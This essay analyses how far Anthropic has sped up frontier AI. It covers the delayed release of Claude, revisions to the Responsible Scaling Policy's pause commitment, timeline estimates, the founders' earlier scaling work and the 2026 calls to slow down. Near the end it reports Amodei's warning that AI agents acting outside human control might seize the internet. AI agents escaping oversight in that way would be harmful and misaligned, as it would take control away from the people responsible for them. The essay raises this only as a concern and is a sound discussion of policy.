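Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back delayed the public release of this kind of chatbot by about eight months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The delay was shorter if the spring version of Claude wasn't ready for release. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the boom that followed ChatGPT might have begun earlier.

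Some people thought Anthropic had promised more than this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and others who talked to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, believed afterwards that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not release models that pushed the frontier forward. A commenter on a forum post of the company's document *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* relayed an employee's remark that Anthropic wanted to be among the leading developers but not first, to avoid speeding up the race. These accounts come from private conversations. Someone who later joined the company had understood its plan to be vaguer and to involve thinking carefully about each release.

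When Anthropic released Claude 3 in early 2024, it said the models set new industry benchmarks. Anthropic's defenders replied that Claude 3 was only about as good as GPT-4. That defence became harder to make in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model to reach 130 on the ECI.

### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

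In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and one of stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. An employee's personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

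The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), bases the change on the claim that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. If several labs are close in capability and some are careless about safety, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

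The company itself judges how close its rivals are, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to think they are close. But the leads reported earlier suggest it would often be right to think so, because half of the leading models since GPT-4 held first place for about seven weeks or less.

The July version also clarified the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. If AI progress were steady, but Anthropic estimated that it would have slowed sharply without AI tools, the company would not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to warn of progress that is about to become runaway. That is a reasonable purpose, but it means Anthropic's tools could be speeding up the field considerably without crossing the threshold.

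### The estimate of three to five months

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a "playbook" for reducing the risks of AI. One of his suggestions was a successful, careful AI lab. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

A commenter objected that such a lab would make the race worse, and guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and shortened timelines by 3–5 months. Most of the estimate came from the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Google was not yet a serious competitor, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at each level for longer. The commenter also distrusted the argument that others would have done the same anyway, since an extra competitor can attract investment and show other companies that competing is possible.

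Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to conclude that transformative AI would arrive some months early because a product had. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have carried on with its research. The labs that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Governments would also have started paying attention later, which could have delayed regulation.

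The commenter thought that releasing a product three months earlier could speed up AI by more than three months overall, because early products bring in money and staff that lead to further advances. Karnofsky answered that this money and staff would almost certainly have arrived before transformative AI anyway, so bringing all of it forward by three months would bring transformative AI forward by three months at most.

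Estimates of ChatGPT's effect provide a rough check. Habryka thought that powerful AI would have come 8–16 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and Christiano thought 1–4 weeks. Even if OpenAI released ChatGPT only because of Anthropic, the speedup would be less than four months by Habryka's higher figure. If there was a 25% chance that OpenAI would not have released ChatGPT without Anthropic, Anthropic's share is 2–4 weeks by Habryka's figures and 2–7 days by Christiano's. For the total to reach 3–5 months, Anthropic must also have had a large effect on GPT-4's release date or on something else. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's influence on GPT-4 would mostly have been on how long OpenAI waited to release it.

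Karnofsky himself worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022. By 2023 he thought one more careful lab would add much less to it, because ChatGPT had already set off the race, though he remained ambivalent.

A later analysis on LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion. Its author thinks that Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably shortened timelines significantly, but that Anthropic now shortens them "at least a little", mainly by pressuring OpenAI to release models with less care. The author adds that Anthropic could leave the date of powerful AI unchanged and still make the race worse, by encouraging more companies and countries to race openly and cooperate less.

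Epoch AI's scores provide another check on Anthropic's effect since 2023. Of the eight ECI levels used earlier to test the effect of removing OpenAI, an Anthropic model reached only level 130 first. Without Anthropic's models, OpenAI's o1-mini would have been first to pass that level, less than three months later, and the other seven dates would be unchanged. This suggests that Anthropic directly moved the frontier very little up to mid-2026, but it assumes that OpenAI would have released its models on the same dates without a strong competitor, which the critics doubt. The scores also end before November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record.

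### The founders' work at OpenAI

A critique posted on an effective altruism forum in 2025 focuses on what Anthropic's founders did before they founded the company. Its author doesn't claim to give a balanced account and relies heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to gain a lead over less careful competitors and time to make the models safe. In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published the *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing power, data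 and parameters. The critic asks why people who wanted time for safety work would show competitors how to go faster.

Anthropic itself credits its founding team with developing the scaling laws and leading the effort to train GPT-3, and nobody disputes these contributions. People disagree about how soon someone else would have done the same.

The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. According to Hao, Google's leaders refused to combine the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Meta's leaders turned down researchers who wanted to build large language models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for.

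Cottier's estimates are much lower. He thought GPT-3 came about 11 months early and sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months. Google had also trained an unusually expensive chatbot, Meena, before GPT-3 came out, so OpenAI was not the only company willing to scale up. DeepMind's work on scaling before GPT-3 is some of the best evidence that rivals were already moving in the same direction, but Hao's book weakens it. Hao reports that when Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he brought a memo arguing for scaling and circulated it there. DeepMind's early start therefore came partly from OpenAI. Cottier estimated only the effect of GPT-3 itself, so six months may be too low for OpenAI's whole effect on DeepMind.

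Even if the founders' work at OpenAI sped up AI by years, Anthropic didn't cause that speedup, because OpenAI published GPT-3 before Anthropic was founded in 2021. The founders' earlier work matters for judging how much to trust their plans, but someone deciding whether to join Anthropic in 2026 can't undo it.

### When few people believed in it

The first labs that set out to build human-level AI may have been harder to replace than any lab is today. In a LessWrong discussion from about the end of 2023, one participant pointed out that the founders of those labs had believed in the goal when most researchers considered it fringe and few investors were interested. Companies that followed profits might have improved their products step by step and taken a few decades longer. The participant compared the project to building the first atomic bomb, which needed talented people, a lot of money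 and leaders with a clear aim in the same place. By this argument, showing that other people had the same idea isn't enough to show that the early labs were replaceable.

An opponent gave the example of the telephone, which several people were close to inventing. The opponent argued that progress in AI depends mainly on the supply of powerful chips, and that as long as manufacturers keep selling them, someone will want to find out what they can do. The opponent also mentioned EleutherAI, whose attempt to copy GPT-3 supports both sides. It shows that people outside the leading labs shared the ambition, but a shortage of chips kept the group from matching the model.

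Anthropic's founders started the company after this early period. By 2021 anyone could read about GPT-3, and DeepMind had finished training a better model. Since then, Meta and xAI have each put the equivalent of more than half a million H100s into frontier AI. The old argument that a lab matters because nobody else would have tried mostly no longer applies.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders argue that rivals would have taken its place. If the company had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger. A LessWrong contributor who is undecided about Anthropic complained in 2026 that critics tend to compare reality with a world where nothing replaced the company, when the likely alternative was a frontier led by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contributor doubted that those two would have worked as closely with government testers as Anthropic did.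 In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected partners first so they could fix their software, and it isn't obvious that another lab would have done the same.

Anthropic's defenders also argue that little of its capability research reaches its rivals. The LessWrong analysis found no sign that the company revealed much about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek had thoroughly exposed the technique. If Anthropic trails the leader, a method it keeps secret doesn't advance the frontier.

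But competitors can learn things from Anthropic's products that they can't learn from its papers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) names large-scale distillation of American models as one reason Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier. If so, selling access to Claude spreads some of what Anthropic has learned, even though the company doesn't disclose its methods. The earlier evidence on distillation suggests that this mainly helps labs that are behind.

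*2028* also gives a reason for wanting American labs to be ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic argues that if they were level, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12–24 months. A lead also grows if the follower slows down, so this isn't necessarily an argument for moving the frontier faster. Two of the three policies Anthropic recommends, tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, are meant to slow China. The third is faster adoption of AI in democracies.

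Defenders also credit Anthropic with improving safety practice elsewhere. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Rules like these could slow rivals a little if developers had to finish tests before a release. But the main purpose of the rules is to make AI safer however fast it arrives, so most of this benefit doesn't reduce Anthropic's net acceleration of AI.

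If rivals would have done Anthropic's capability research anyway, they might also have written safety frameworks anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs so soon after Anthropic's that they may already have been working on them. According to the 2025 critique, any leading company would also have had to make its chatbot behave acceptably, because customers and regulators insist on it.

Anthropic's defenders reasonably answer that companies gain much more from a better model than from a rule that limits them. If Anthropic hadn't done its capability research, many other companies would have, but perhaps fewer would have done its safety work. This argument is more convincing for safety work that costs a company money, such as a promise to pause, than for work that makes a product easier to sell, such as training a chatbot to be polite. Anthropic has since weakened its own promise to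 pause.

### Three comparisons

If nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021, the effect on the field would have depended on what its founders did instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the field would have kept their work, and OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor. If they had left AI, the field would have lost some of the people who had done most to scale up language models. In the race models described earlier, losing one of six competitors changes the others' speed only slightly, but losing the only serious rival can slow the leader a lot. OpenAI had few close competitors in early 2023, so the claim that Anthropic sped it up is more plausible for that period than for 2026.

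If Anthropic stopped today, the field would lose some or all of the company's computing power. Anthropic had about 19% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates the five largest American labs used at the end of 2025. If nobody took over its chips or researchers, and the field's inputs kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a distant milestone would come at most 2.8 months later. If rivals absorbed 70% of Anthropic's share, the delay would be a little over three weeks. They would have good reason to do so, since they are short of chips, and xAI already owns one of the data centres that Anthropic rents.

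These figures leave out effects on competition and investment. If Anthropic's success was also attracting money to its rivals, closing it could reduce the field's growth rate and lengthen the delay. The delay would be shorter if Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI and OpenAI spent the extra revenue on research.

Anthropic could also keep operating but publish and release less. It already publishes little capability research, so the main change would be fewer or later product releases. Competitors would have less to copy and less reason to hurry, and Anthropic would have less revenue to spend on chips. But its own researchers would still have the newest models. If those models make research much faster, Anthropic could pull further ahead out of public view, and the frontier would seem to outsiders to slow down even if it was moving as fast as before.

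### The argument for shutting down

A 2026 post on an effective altruism forum argues that a frontier AI company, no matter which one, should close and announce that it can't make its technology safe. The author expects governments to take the danger much more seriously if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gives up its business over it. At least three AI companies have said they might prefer to slow down but that others would carry on recklessly. If one of them stopped, the rest would have evidence that coordination is possible.

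The author admits that a shutdown alone probably wouldn't bring about a coordinated slowdown or good regulation. Still, a small chance of a large political effect can matter more than the loss of the company's research. If Anthropic's closure had a 5% chance of leading to an agreement that delayed powerful AI by two years, the expected delay would be 1.2 months, compared with about three weeks from losing its research if rivals took over most of its staff and chips. The 5% is illustrative, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real probability.

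One objection is that a lab that has shut down can't do safety research. The author replies that the company could stay open without building more powerful models, and spend all its money on safety research and international coordination until it runs out. Researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' newest ones. This only partly answers *Core views*, because Anthropic expects some dangers to appear only in models that don't exist yet. Anthropic would need rivals to build those models and let it study them.

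A commenter on the post thought that hardly anyone would believe most labs' reasons for closing, because people would assume a struggling company was making excuses for losing money. The commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the only labs whose closure ordinary people and politicians would take seriously. The closure most likely to have a political effect would therefore be one that the company's investors least want.

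### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together, as Quartz (2026) reported. They argued that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors. They thought slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a critical response. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

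Clark and Favaro didn't propose that Anthropic stop by itself. In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, they accepted that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would achieve much less because "it would change who the front-runner is". The same argument about replaceability appears in Anthropic's revised policy.

The following month, staff from the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace. In *Import AI 467*, Clark lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among the signatories, along with chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according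 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed it, thinks most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz includes Ball's comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. Irving, who had once brought the argument for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind, rejected this description. He thought the situation had become too dangerous for anyone to do capability research at a frontier lab, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree, but had become much less confident that Irving was wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders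 wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they stop developing AI, and quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind.

In September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown and warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He had previously written that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable".

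In October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Their departure would probably affect Anthropic more than its rivals, since it has hired many people who were worried about AI. If they all left the industry, neither Anthropic nor its rivals could easily replace them. But if only the most cautious people left, the remaining staff might be more willing to go fast, and Anthropic might slow down less than one would expect from the number of resignations.

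On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei still considered a halt "infeasible and undesirable", but called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

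If one model is delayed by six weeks, the delay to the frontier depends on how far ahead of rivals that model would have been. If the model would have led the field by seven weeks, the frontier reaches that level six weeks late. If a rival was only two weeks behind, the delay is two weeks, and if Anthropic wasn't going to lead, there is no delay. Anthropic may also recover some of the time, because its researchers can use the chips for other experiments while they wait.

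Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one, the wait sets Anthropic back by just over a day. If the new model doubles the speed, the wait sets it back by a week. Lotz reports that Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit, and these figures suggest that its effect is very small unless each model is far better than the last.

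### How to test the claims

Much of the evidence that would settle the dispute exists, but inside companies.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early | OpenAI's release plans from 2022 and early 2023 | The dates stayed the same after OpenAI learned about Claude |
| Earlier products bring powerful AI forward by as much | Rivals' research budgets and training schedules before and after each release | Rivals launched products sooner but trained later models on their old schedules |
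| The founders' work on scaling saved the field years | Google's, DeepMind's and Meta's plans before GPT-3 | Teams with no link to OpenAI had already planned models as large |
| Rivals would replace Anthropic's research | Records of who takes over its chips, staff and customers when it gives them up | Chips stand idle, or researchers leave AI |
| Little of its capability research leaks | Sealed, dated records of when each lab developed the same methods | Rivals adopt unpublished methods soon after hiring Anthropic staff |
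| Anthropic improved its rivals' safety practice | Drafts of their safety frameworks from before September 2023 | Rivals had already written similar commitments |
| If one lab stops, others will find it easier to stop | Rivals' schedules after Anthropic's six-week delay | Rivals speed up to take advantage of it |

Outsiders may soon see some of this evidence. The trial between Musk and OpenAI has already revealed some of Microsoft's internal messages from before ChatGPT, and further lawsuits could reveal OpenAI's release plans. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it will have to publish regular accounts, which should show how fast its spending on computing grows, though not what its rivals would have bought if Anthropic had not.
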